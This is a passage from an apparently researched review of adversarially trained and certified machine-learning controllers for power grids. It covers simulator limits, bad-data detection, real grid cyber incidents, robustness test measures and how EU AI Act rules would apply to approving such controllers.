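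*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to control frequency by imitating an optimizer. A training constraint makes a measure of the total deviation fall at every step once the disturbance has passed. The proof uses a linear model with four variables. In a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid, frequency sometimes went slightly outside its limits.

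### Proving how far an output can change

A certified policy comes with a proof that its output stays within some range for every allowed input. Suppose a policy switches on a capacitor whenever the score 0.95 − v is positive, and the voltage reading v is 0.93. If the reading could be wrong by up to 0.01, the score lies between 0.01 and 0.03, so the policy is certain to switch on the capacitor. If the error could be up to 0.1, the score lies between −0.08 and 0.12, so the action could change and can't be certified.

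For a neural network, the exact range is hard to compute, so fast methods calculate a wider one. If the wider range includes negative scores, the true range may or may not include them. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) explains that the answer may then be "unknown". Even a successful certificate shows only that the policy's action stays the same, and that action might have been a bad one to begin with.

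In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) certified much larger systems, although their networks imitate an optimizer and do not use reinforcement learning. One type of network predicts the voltages across the grid from the demand. The researchers calculated the worst limit violations for any demand between 60 and 100 percent of nominal and added them to the training penalty.

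On a 793-bus grid, this training lowered the proven limit on voltage violations from 53 times nominal voltage to 0.35. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. A violation of 0.35 would be disastrous on a real grid, so the proven limit is not yet low enough to rely on. On a 57-bus grid, the researchers proved that the network's predicted voltages never overload a line. The networks that predict voltages ran at least 6,780 times faster than the conventional solver, and the extra penalty lengthened their training by at most 42 percent.

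These certificates assume that the demand readings are correct. If they are false, the network chooses settings that suit the wrong demand.

### Combining the methods

An adversarially trained policy could propose recovery actions, and a shield could catch its mistakes. The adversary should attack the policy and shield together during training, because it may find situations where the shield blocks a useful action or accepts a dangerous one. The policy might also come to depend on the shield, as some of van der Sar and colleagues' controllers depended on an automatic rule for restoring the standard layout.

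Some researchers build corrections into training so that the policy learns from them. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) identifies unsafe actions during training, supplies better ones, and uses an adjustable penalty to discourage voltage violations. It reports fewer voltage problems than other learned controllers and low power losses. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) instead combines a neural network with an optimization method that uses live measurements to adjust inverters on a feeder.

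Penalties alone may not be enough. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems built on Grid2Op, includes a version of PPO trained with penalties for overloads and lost supply. On a 14-bus grid, this version performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without the penalties. A much simpler rule, the 95 percent threshold for acting described earlier, raised ordinary PPO's survival from 74 to 99 percent of the run on the 14-bus grid, but only from 6 to 17 percent on a 36-bus grid.

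None of these studies compares adversarial training with the alternatives under the same attacks and computing budget. A fair comparison would limit computation both in training and at run time. Zetto and colleagues' search controller, for example, uses up to 250 simulations per decision and trained for about 40 million steps, while the best PPO controller in their comparison trained for about 100,000. A fair comparison would also let the adversary falsify the readings used by the shield or optimizer. Otherwise, those methods would have accurate information that the trained policy lacked.

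## Would the gains carry over to a real grid?

No operator has reported using an adversarially trained controller on a real grid, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether the gains would carry over. They are most likely to do so where the danger is a slow overload, which the simulators model fairly well. Gains in simulation are a weaker guide to how a controller would handle failures that develop in seconds, or false readings that a real control center would reject.

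### What the simulators leave out

Every five minutes, Grid2Op calculates a new steady state (the power flows once the grid has settled), but a real grid may not settle. *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) warns that generators can fall out of step with each other after an outage, which can make the grid unstable or leave it in a different state from the predicted one. In an example from *Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2018), steady-state calculations rated the combined loss of five substations as non-critical, but in a dynamic simulation the whole system collapsed at the 63rd second. A collapse that fast would fit inside one Grid2Op step, so a controller would have no chance to act. Some other combinations look critical in steady-state calculations but turn out not to be.

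The size of the error varies. *A Comprehensive Framework based on Dynamic and Steady State Analysis* (2022) finds that steady-state studies overstate how well a grid withstands extreme weather, because they leave out instability and the automatic disconnections that follow it. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), a least-cost generator schedule met every voltage limit until the simulation added a fault. After the fault, 32 to 67 buses ended up above the limit, but by at most 0.00044 of nominal voltage.

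L2RPN controllers also get no practice at two of an operator's main tasks, controlling voltage and balancing generation with consumption, because, as van der Sar and colleagues point out, the environment does both. lightsim2grid, a fast solver written for Grid2Op, adds further simplifications, which its *Disclaimer* lists. It doesn't enforce limits on generators' reactive power, so the simulation is too optimistic when a real generator would run out of capacity to hold up the voltage after an outage. It also keeps transformer taps fixed while it calculates, which can make the simulation too pessimistic because real taps can move to correct a voltage.

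Protection settings matter most to controllers that react to outages instead of preparing for them. L2RPN disconnects every overloaded line after the same 10 to 15 minutes, or sooner if its loading passes 200 percent, whereas engineers set real relays line by line. In the earlier example, a city that loses one of its three import lines needs 20 megawatts of extra local generation. With 10 minutes to act, generators have to add 2 megawatts a minute. If the real relay trips after two minutes, they have to add 10 megawatts a minute. In the Czech incident, the operator switched off the overloaded line eight and a half minutes after the first break, sooner than the competition's rule would have.

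Delay can make a stable controller unstable. In the earlier example of an inverter that moves its reactive power part of the way toward a target, a step size of 0.4 shrinks any deviation by 40 percent per step. Suppose the voltage reading arrives one step late. The deviation q then follows

qₜ₊₁ = 0.6qₜ − 1.2qₜ₋₁,

and it grows by about 10 percent per step. With a step size of 0.1 it still dies out, so a cautious design can tolerate the delay. Training without delays gives a controller no reason to be cautious.

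People and equipment also limit what a controller can do. A Grid2Op action takes effect at the next step, but some real switches need a person on site. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software for Dutch operators and lists excluding such switches as a future improvement. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) devote a chapter of *Power Grid Topology Control* to the problem of getting from one layout to another. They note that this problem becomes more important as operators switch more often, as they could with a learned controller.

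A grid operator can disconnect a few customers to save the rest of the grid, but L2RPN training doesn't reward a controller for doing this, because any loss of supply normally ends the run. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, Grid2Op 1.11.0 added an option to continue after the controller disconnects a load or generator, but the option is off by default.

Finally, real grids change. The Dutch region in Viebahn and colleagues' study has seen a sharp rise in requests to connect solar parks, which reverse some of the flows that operators are used to. A controller trained on last year's grid would need retraining, and so would its adversary, because different lines may have become dangerous. Transfer learning could reuse what a controller has already learned, but van der Sar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet explored it for this task.

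### From 59 lines to a national grid

Pan and colleagues wrote that it is "reasonable to expect that our results will hold in the real-world regime." Their reasons were that their grids were approaching the size of real ones and that other researchers were working on larger-scale reinforcement learning.

The first reason is weak. They call their larger grid "IEEE 118-bus", after a standard test system, but it is only part of that system, with 36 substations and 59 lines. Their introduction gives about 3.9 × 10⁷⁶ possible layouts for the full system, while the part they tested has 1.9 × 10²¹. A national transmission grid can have thousands of substations. The second reason concerns training speed, not robustness. Four years later, van der Sar and colleagues still called scalability a key open challenge and thought full experiments with large action sets might be infeasible even on the test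 grids.

A larger grid may be easier to keep running, because an outage mostly affects nearby lines and leaves more ways to route power around it. On Malik's 118-bus grid, for instance, every controller survived the whole test. But a larger grid also has more combinations of outages, which makes it harder for the adversary to find the harmful ones.

Pan and colleagues found that training on well-chosen line cuts works better than training on random ones, and this has a good chance of holding at full scale. It depends only on some lines mattering much more than others, as they do on any grid. The advantage might grow on a larger grid, because random cuts would hit the critical lines less often. There is no similar reason to expect a gain of the same size, because it was measured on one grid, with one controller and about ten attackable lines.

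### Which false readings would a control center catch?

Control centers don't usually act on raw readings. A program called a state estimator looks for the voltages and flows that best fit all the measurements together, and bad-data detection then checks how well they fit. The usual measure is

J = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value it should have if the grid is in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The estimator chooses x to make J as small as possible. If J is still larger than ordinary meter errors would explain, at least one reading is probably wrong.

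For example, two points on a feeder might have true voltages of 1.00 and 0.98. Both voltages are measured, and a third measurement, calculated from the power flowing between the points, gives a voltage drop of 0.02. All three measurements have a typical error of 0.005. Ordinary errors push J above 6.6 only one time in a hundred, so 6.6 can serve as the alarm level.

| Case | First voltage | Second voltage | Voltage drop | J |
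|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Second reading 0.1 too high | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 133 |
| Readings shifted in opposite directions | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 533 |
| Both readings 0.1 too high | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

An error of 0.1 in one reading would always set off the alarm. The alarm level corresponds to an error of about 0.022, so errors well below that would usually pass. The last case passes too, because the readings agree with each other. Catching it would take other information, such as a trustworthy voltage reading at the substation.

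In Chung and Zhang's test, the attacks could change each voltage by up to 0.1 without keeping neighboring readings consistent. On a feeder with plenty of meters, a detector would flag many of these false readings. But distribution feeders often have few meters, and their estimators fill the gaps with load forecasts, so more false readings would get through.

A bound of 10 percent on each reading is therefore the wrong shape as well as a large size. It allows many patterns that a detector would catch and treats them the same as the few that would pass. A more realistic set of false readings ŝ would add a second condition:

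|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i, and J(ŝ) ≤ τ,

where τ is the detector's alarm level. Scores under attack might improve, because the adversary would have fewer options. They might also get worse. A controller trained on inconsistent readings may have learned to discount a meter that disagrees with its neighbors, and that habit is useless when all the meters agree.

The controller must also act without any readings that bad-data detection rejects, so its training should include missing data as well as false data. Bad-data detection makes little difference to the controller's task when a line is cut, because the line really is out of service.

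### How real attacks and failures compare

The best-documented attacks on grids look different from the ones in these studies. In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a 2016 alert from the US agency ICS-CERT. An L2RPN opponent cuts one line at a time, or at most one per region, whereas the Ukrainian attackers opened many breakers within a short period, through the same control systems that a learned controller would use to send its commands.

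On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national incident-response team. The farms lost communication with the distribution operator but kept generating electricity.

Such an attack would leave a Volt-VAR controller unable to read or command many inverters at once. Chung and Zhang's controller was not trained for this, because their adversary falsified voltages but left every device working. The studies of altered inverter settings assume a worse outcome than the one in Poland, where generation continued. A useful training disturbance would freeze a group of inverters at their last settings and hide their readings for several hours.

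Accidents can also be harsher than the simulated attacks. Pan and colleagues' adversary had to wait about four hours between cuts, but the Czech grid had several losses within minutes. The Iberian blackout and the failure in North Macedonia were voltage problems, so training against an adversary that only cuts lines would not have prepared a controller for either.

In one respect, the simulated adversaries are stronger than any attacker in these incidents, because they can practice against the controller for thousands of episodes or calculate errors from its neural network. None of these incidents involved small, calculated errors in a learned controller's readings. But attackers have had little reason to try this while so few learned controllers are in operation, so the record can't show how likely such attacks will be later.

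### Can an adversary stand in for simulator error?

Adversarial training could help even if nobody attacks the grid, because a simulator is always somewhat wrong, and a controller that copes with an adversary's disturbances may also cope with the simulator's errors. The idea comes from robotics. Pinto and colleagues used an adversary's pushes to represent errors in friction. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues let an adversary alter a simulated robot's physical properties, its state or its observations. Properties such as mass and friction could vary from half to one and a half times their normal values. The adversary acted more often as training went on, because the controllers needed to learn the undisturbed task first.

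Mandlekar and colleagues report better resistance to such changes on four simulated tasks and give a partial explanation from control theory. In simple linear systems, a controller that needs nearly all its available force to maintain stability can fail after a small change in the system. Similarly, a battery already running at full power has no more power to give if the simulator underestimated the overload. Training against disturbances can teach a controller to keep some capacity in reserve.

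The argument can be made exact. Suppose that, whatever the state and the controller's action, some move allowed to the adversary would make the simulator do what the real grid does. If the adversary can act at every step, one possible adversary is then a perfect imitation of reality, so

real score ≥ min over ν of J(π, ν).

The controller's worst-case score in the simulator is a guaranteed minimum for its score on the real grid.

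The condition also shows why the argument often fails. Suppose the city's three import lines can carry only 72 megawatts each on a hot day, while the simulator assumes 80. To survive the loss of any one line, the city must cap its imports at 144 megawatts instead of 160. A controller trained against an adversary that only cuts lines could settle on 160 and appear secure in simulation, because cutting lines can't reproduce the error in the limits. An adversary that can also lower the thermal limits by 10 percent would teach the controller the right cap, and randomly varying the limits might do the same.

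An adversary cannot reproduce some of a simulator's errors at all. A steady-state simulator, for example, does not model frequency oscillations, so no adversary inside it can cause one. The robotics experiments are also limited evidence, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested their controllers on altered simulations instead of real robots, and they knew which properties would change and by how much. With a real grid, the most serious errors may be in properties that nobody thought to vary.

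### What operators have tried

The reinforcement-learning controller that has come closest to real operation appears to be one in China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) describes a prototype in the control center of State Grid's Jiangsu company that regulated voltages and reduced losses, exchanging data with the center's energy management system every five minutes. The reported evidence comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid, in which the controller chose an action in under 20 milliseconds. These studies show that the controller can handle real data fast enough, but not how the grid behaved after carrying out its commands.

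Two other Chinese projects used real data but did not control a live grid. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) tested controllers on planning cases from State Grid's Zhejiang company. One controller adjusts generators over a wide area, and local ones move load at individual substations if overloads remain. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operational data from the East China Grid. Three of its controllers solved every frequency problem in the tests but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases respectively.

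Europe's main control-room topology tool, GridOptions, doesn't use reinforcement learning. The Dutch grid company TenneT developed the tool, which advises operators on how to arrange nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid. Viebahn and colleagues explain that it calculates the flows for every relevant layout, with and without outages, and then searches for good schedules for the next day. Simple schedules often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. Because the full search was slow and unfamiliar schedules every day would have overwhelmed the operators, the first deployment used a fixed shortlist, which the team planned to update about once a month.

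The operator makes the final choice. GridOptions checks its proposals with TenneT's existing commercial power-flow software, but its first version did not assess fast dynamics. TenneT's researchers have since worked on both search and machine learning. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) plans day-ahead layouts with exact enumeration and an evolutionary algorithm. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses neural networks instead, on the grounds that simulation-based methods are impractical for large real grids.

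The French operator RTE has done the most to promote adversarial training for grids, through L2RPN and its opponent. But Omnes and colleagues, who worked at RTE, ran their study on a synthetic grid, and there is no public record of RTE using the resulting controllers in live operation. In Germany, the *InnOpTEM* project includes multi-agent reinforcement learning among four approaches to topology control, which for now serve mainly as decision support. The British operator NESO reviewed topology-optimization tools and concluded that they remain in test environments or give limited support to control rooms. The tools are not connected to the systems operators use to monitor and control the grid.

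Switzerland has gone further with automation, though for a different task. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* chooses which reserves to activate when generation and consumption differ, then activates them under operators' supervision but without waiting for a person. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that it went into live operation between January and May 2025. Before that it was an advisory tool that the control room hardly used, partly because it took too much time. A Swissgrid job advertisement mentions machine-learning models and optimization, but none of the company's descriptions mentions reinforcement learning. The autopilot shows that a grid operator will let software act alone on a well-defined task, although choosing reserves involves very different risks from switching lines.

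Utilities have also not yet accepted machine-learning methods at full scale, mainly because of safety concerns and because the methods are hard to interpret, according to Glover and Dubey (2025) in *Learning Volt-VAR Droop Curves to Optimally Coordinate Photovoltaic (PV) Smart Inverters*.

No public evidence shows that any of these systems had adversarial training. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory microgrid study described earlier comes closest to a realistic test of a controller trained under attack, because its real-time simulator captures the fast dynamics that Grid2Op omits. A natural next step would be a test with physical inverters and real communication delays, which would not put any customer's supply at risk.

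## How could an operator test and approve such a controller?

A grid operator can already measure in simulation how well a learned controller performs under faults and attacks, but would have to choose its own pass mark. European law requires robustness but sets no numerical threshold, and most of the standards meant to fill in the details are unfinished. Testing matters even if the controller only advises a person, because that person may be looking at the same false readings as the controller.

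### Three ways to falsify the readings

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes a set of measures for such tests and applies them to a trained baseline controller that comes with Grid2Op, on the 14-substation grid. The results are averages over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. Three adversaries changed the controller's observations but not the grid itself.

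The random adversary simulates broken meters. At each step, a new fault starts with probability p and affects one reading of generation, load or line flow. One fault in five sets the reading to zero, and the others multiply it by a random factor. A fault lasts six steps on average, so about one reading is wrong at any moment when p is 20 percent, and about six are wrong when p is 100 percent.

The gradient adversary makes a black-box attack at every step. It nudges each reading up and down, records how strongly the controller still favors its best action, and estimates slopes from the results. It then uses these slopes in projected gradient descent (PGD) to move each reading by up to 10 percent. Tjhay and colleagues took that limit from an earlier study, which found that state estimation misses errors up to this size. That finding won't hold for every grid, as the earlier example with two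 voltage meters shows.

The learned adversary uses Q-learning to decide when and how to attack. It can calculate errors, again within 10 percent, that steer the controller toward a particular action. It can also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which is far outside that limit and easier for a control center to notice.

### Measures and results

The main measures compare a run with false readings to the same run with true ones:

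- Lost reward is the total reward with true readings minus the total with false ones.
- Changed decisions are the steps at which false readings led the controller to a different action. A similarity score from 0 to 1 rates how close the new action is to the original.
- Steps survived is the time before the grid fails.
- Reward per action is the total reward divided by the number of steps at which the controller did something.
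- Recovery has two parts, the time until the reward reaches its lowest point and the time from there to its next high point.

In the next table, the percentages are relative to the same controller with true readings.

| Adversary | Total reward and steps survived | Reward per action | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | Similarity | Decline / recovery (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 20% | above 90% | well below 100% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 479 / 527 |
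| Random, p = 100% | not both above 90% | well below 100% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 431 / 405 |
| Gradient | above 90% | above 120% | 1.7 | 0.240 | 476 / 467 |
| Learned | below 30% | below 30% | 53.4 | 0.025 | 424 / 518 |

A grid operator who tested this controller only with random faults and gradient attacks might have approved it, but the learned adversary cut its reward and survival by more than 70 percent. Better timing or the larger errors may explain the damage, and the experiment does not separate the two. It also includes no adversarially trained controller, so it shows how to test one but not whether the training helps.

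The number of changed decisions is a poor measure of harm, as it was in the battery tests described earlier. The learned adversary changed only 1.6 times as many decisions as the heaviest random faults but did far more damage.

The recovery times barely distinguish the adversaries. Tjhay and colleagues write that gradient attacks led to longer declines and recoveries than random faults, but two of the five random settings had longer declines than the gradient attacks, and two had longer recoveries. The learned adversary looks milder than the gradient adversary by one measure, with an average worst drop in reward of 6.5 points compared with 8.5. This is probably because a blackout ends the run, so the figures leave out everything that would have followed.

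Comparing the state of the grid gives a clearer result. After the learned adversary's attacks, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or nearly four days, to reach the closest it came to its undisturbed state. The average was 452 steps after gradient attacks and between 288 and 339 after random faults.

### Why reward per action can rise under attack

Suppose a controller normally earns 1,000 points with 50 actions, or 20 points per action. Under attack it acts only 38 times and earns 930 points, or about 24.5 per action. Its total reward has fallen by 70 points, but its reward per action has risen by 22 percent.

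Tjhay and colleagues interpret the rise in reward per action under gradient attacks as further evidence of resilience. But false readings may also have hidden some problems, so that the controller missed useful actions and the grid had enough spare capacity to survive without them. If the total reward did not rise, a 20 percent increase in reward per action means the controller took at least a sixth fewer actions. Reward per action is more useful for detecting unnecessary switching. Under random faults, for example, the controller kept most of its reward but needed many more actions.

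### Equal losses, different recoveries

Suppose two controllers normally earn 10 points per step, and each loses 60 points under the same attack. The last column assumes one line outage a day at a random time.

| Controller | Points lost per step | Time to recover | Total lost | Chance of an outage before recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 steps (1 hour) | 60 | 4% |
| B | 0.5 | 120 steps (10 hours) | 60 | 42% |

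A and B lose the same total reward. If the grid cannot withstand an outage until the controller has recovered, B is about ten times as likely as A to face one during that time. But A's deeper drop might come from an overloaded line, which protective equipment could disconnect long before the hour is up. The grid operator therefore needs to know the depth and length of each drop, and the line loadings during it.

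### How many runs are enough?

Tjhay and colleagues leave the setting of pass marks to future work with decision-makers. Whatever the mark, 35 runs are too few to show that the risk of blackout is low. If a controller survived all 35, its true failure rate could still be as high as 8 percent per run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 runs without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For 28-day runs, a 1 percent rate means one blackout in about eight years of continuous attack.

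Those 299 runs contain 2.4 million steps. At the speed given earlier for the 36-substation grid, simulating them takes about 65 minutes, plus the controller's computing time. The result would apply only to the adversary in the test, so the grid operator would also have to train new adversaries against the finished controller.

A formal proof can cover every reading within a stated range, which no number of runs can do. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to choose and apply methods for proving that a neural network is robust. Tjhay and colleagues connect their measures to two properties in the standard. Changed decisions relate to stability, meaning that the output stays consistent when the input varies. Steps survived relate to reachability, which here means whether the grid can end up in a failed state.

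Their measures estimate both properties from sample runs but don't prove either. A proof of stability would resemble the earlier one for the capacitor policy. Proving that a grid never reaches a blackout is much harder, because the proof must cover the grid's response as well as the neural network's output, over thousands of steps. Tjhay and colleagues add that the standard mainly suits tasks such as classification and provides no performance metrics.

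### When European law treats a grid controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its main technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, these include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines the term. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of optimization or automation qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

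A controller that relieves overloads exists to prevent blackouts, so it probably has a safety purpose. One that switches lines only to save energy has no such purpose but could still qualify, because a wrong action might cut power to a hospital.

In draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system is high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. A system that warns the control center of a coming outage is excluded, partly because it does not act by itself. None of the examples covers a controller that switches lines automatically, and they predate the July amendment, so they do not settle whether such a controller is high-risk.

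Such a controller would probably be high-risk under this reasoning. Its provider could object that protective relays keep working if the controller fails. The Commission uses a similar argument to exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines from the high-risk category. But relays protect lines by disconnecting them, which is also how a cascade spreads.

A controller that only advises a human operator might still fall under the rules. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human decision-maker does not change a system's purpose, so it does not by itself change the system's class. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but would have to show that recommending a particular switching action is one of them. The industry association Eurelectric (2025) had asked for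 a narrower high-risk class that excluded supportive algorithms.

### What the law asks for, and when

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. In the instructions, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans can help. It must also resist outsiders who try to alter its behavior. Where appropriate, this includes measures against falsified inputs and tampering with training data or pre-trained components.

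A broken meter therefore comes under robustness, and a deliberately falsified reading under cybersecurity. A grid operator would want evidence on both, so it has reason to test with random faults as well as adversaries. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

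According to the EU's Joint Research Centre (2023), the provider can meet part of the cybersecurity duty outside the neural network. One way would be to protect meters and communication links better. The Centre also warns that some systems based on emerging AI techniques may be unable to comply. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets certain of that law's conditions. Its provider still has to show accuracy and robustness.

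These duties apply to grid controllers in the high-risk class from 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. A provider that retrains its controller every year would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

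Providers who follow the EU's harmonized standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. A proof that follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 could help a provider show compliance, but it does not create that presumption.

The American Public Power Association reports that NERC, the North American reliability organization, has published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. The white paper is not binding, unlike NERC's reliability standards. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as decision support, with software making recommendations to the control room.

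### Approval as an adviser

Tjhay and colleagues envision a system that gives the dispatcher (the person on duty in the control room) a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for more information or look for another action.

This protects the grid only if the dispatcher notices bad advice. Suppose a controller makes 100 recommendations a month, two of them harmful, and the dispatcher rejects three quarters of the harmful ones. On average, one gets through every two months. If an attacker then falsifies the readings, 20 recommendations a month might be harmful. The dispatcher sees the same false readings and might reject only a quarter of the harmful recommendations, so 15 would get through each month. The operator therefore needs to test a controller that only advises against false data too, and the dispatcher needs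 some information that the attacker can't alter.

The human oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. In a control room, the context could include a heavy workload or months of good advice from the system. A grid operator could measure the problem by inserting harmful recommendations into simulator training sessions and counting how many the dispatchers reject.

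A dispatcher also needs time to check the controller's advice. There may be enough time when an overloaded line has 10 minutes before it disconnects, but not when an attack makes frequency unstable within seconds.

### Approval for automatic control

An automatic controller can respond to fast failures in time, but nobody reviews its actions before they take effect. Before approving one, an operator would therefore need stronger evidence about rare failures, a list of permitted actions, and a fallback that works without the controller.

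Article 14 also requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system or stop it in a safe state. Stopping the software does not make the grid safe, because the lines and substations stay as the controller left them. L2RPN allows changes at one substation every five minutes, so returning six substations to the standard layout takes half an hour. Tests should include switching the controller off at difficult moments, such as just after an outage, to check whether the dispatchers can keep the grid running.

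Approval could come in stages. The controller might first run on live data with its recommendations hidden from the dispatchers, so that engineers can compare them with what the dispatchers did. It could then give advice, as Swissgrid's autopilot did at first, and later control a few devices where mistakes are easy to reverse. Good results from the advisory stage would not be enough to approve direct control, because they would include the dispatchers' corrections.

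### Where adversarial training could help

| Requirement | Possible contribution of adversarial training | Separate evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to faults | Practice with lost lines and missing readings | Tests with faults left out of training, and a working fallback |
| Resistance to falsified inputs | Less harm from the attacks used in training | New adversaries, and checks that detect false data |
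| Protection of training data and components | None | Secure storage and control over who can change them |
| Stated accuracy | Uncertain, since it raised clean performance in some studies and lowered it in others | Results on the operator's own grid data |
| Human oversight | None | Trials with dispatchers, including stopping the controller |
| Consistent performance over time | A way to prepare for newly dangerous lines | New tests after changes to the grid or the controller |

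Adversarial training is not evidence that a controller meets any of these requirements. The operator should base approval on how the finished controller performs, even if the provider reports that it practiced against a million attacks.

Retraining produces a new policy, so earlier test results no longer apply. The new policy can also forget earlier attacks, as the retrained attack detector did. A grid operator should therefore repeat the tests after each retraining, using the old adversaries as well as any new ones.
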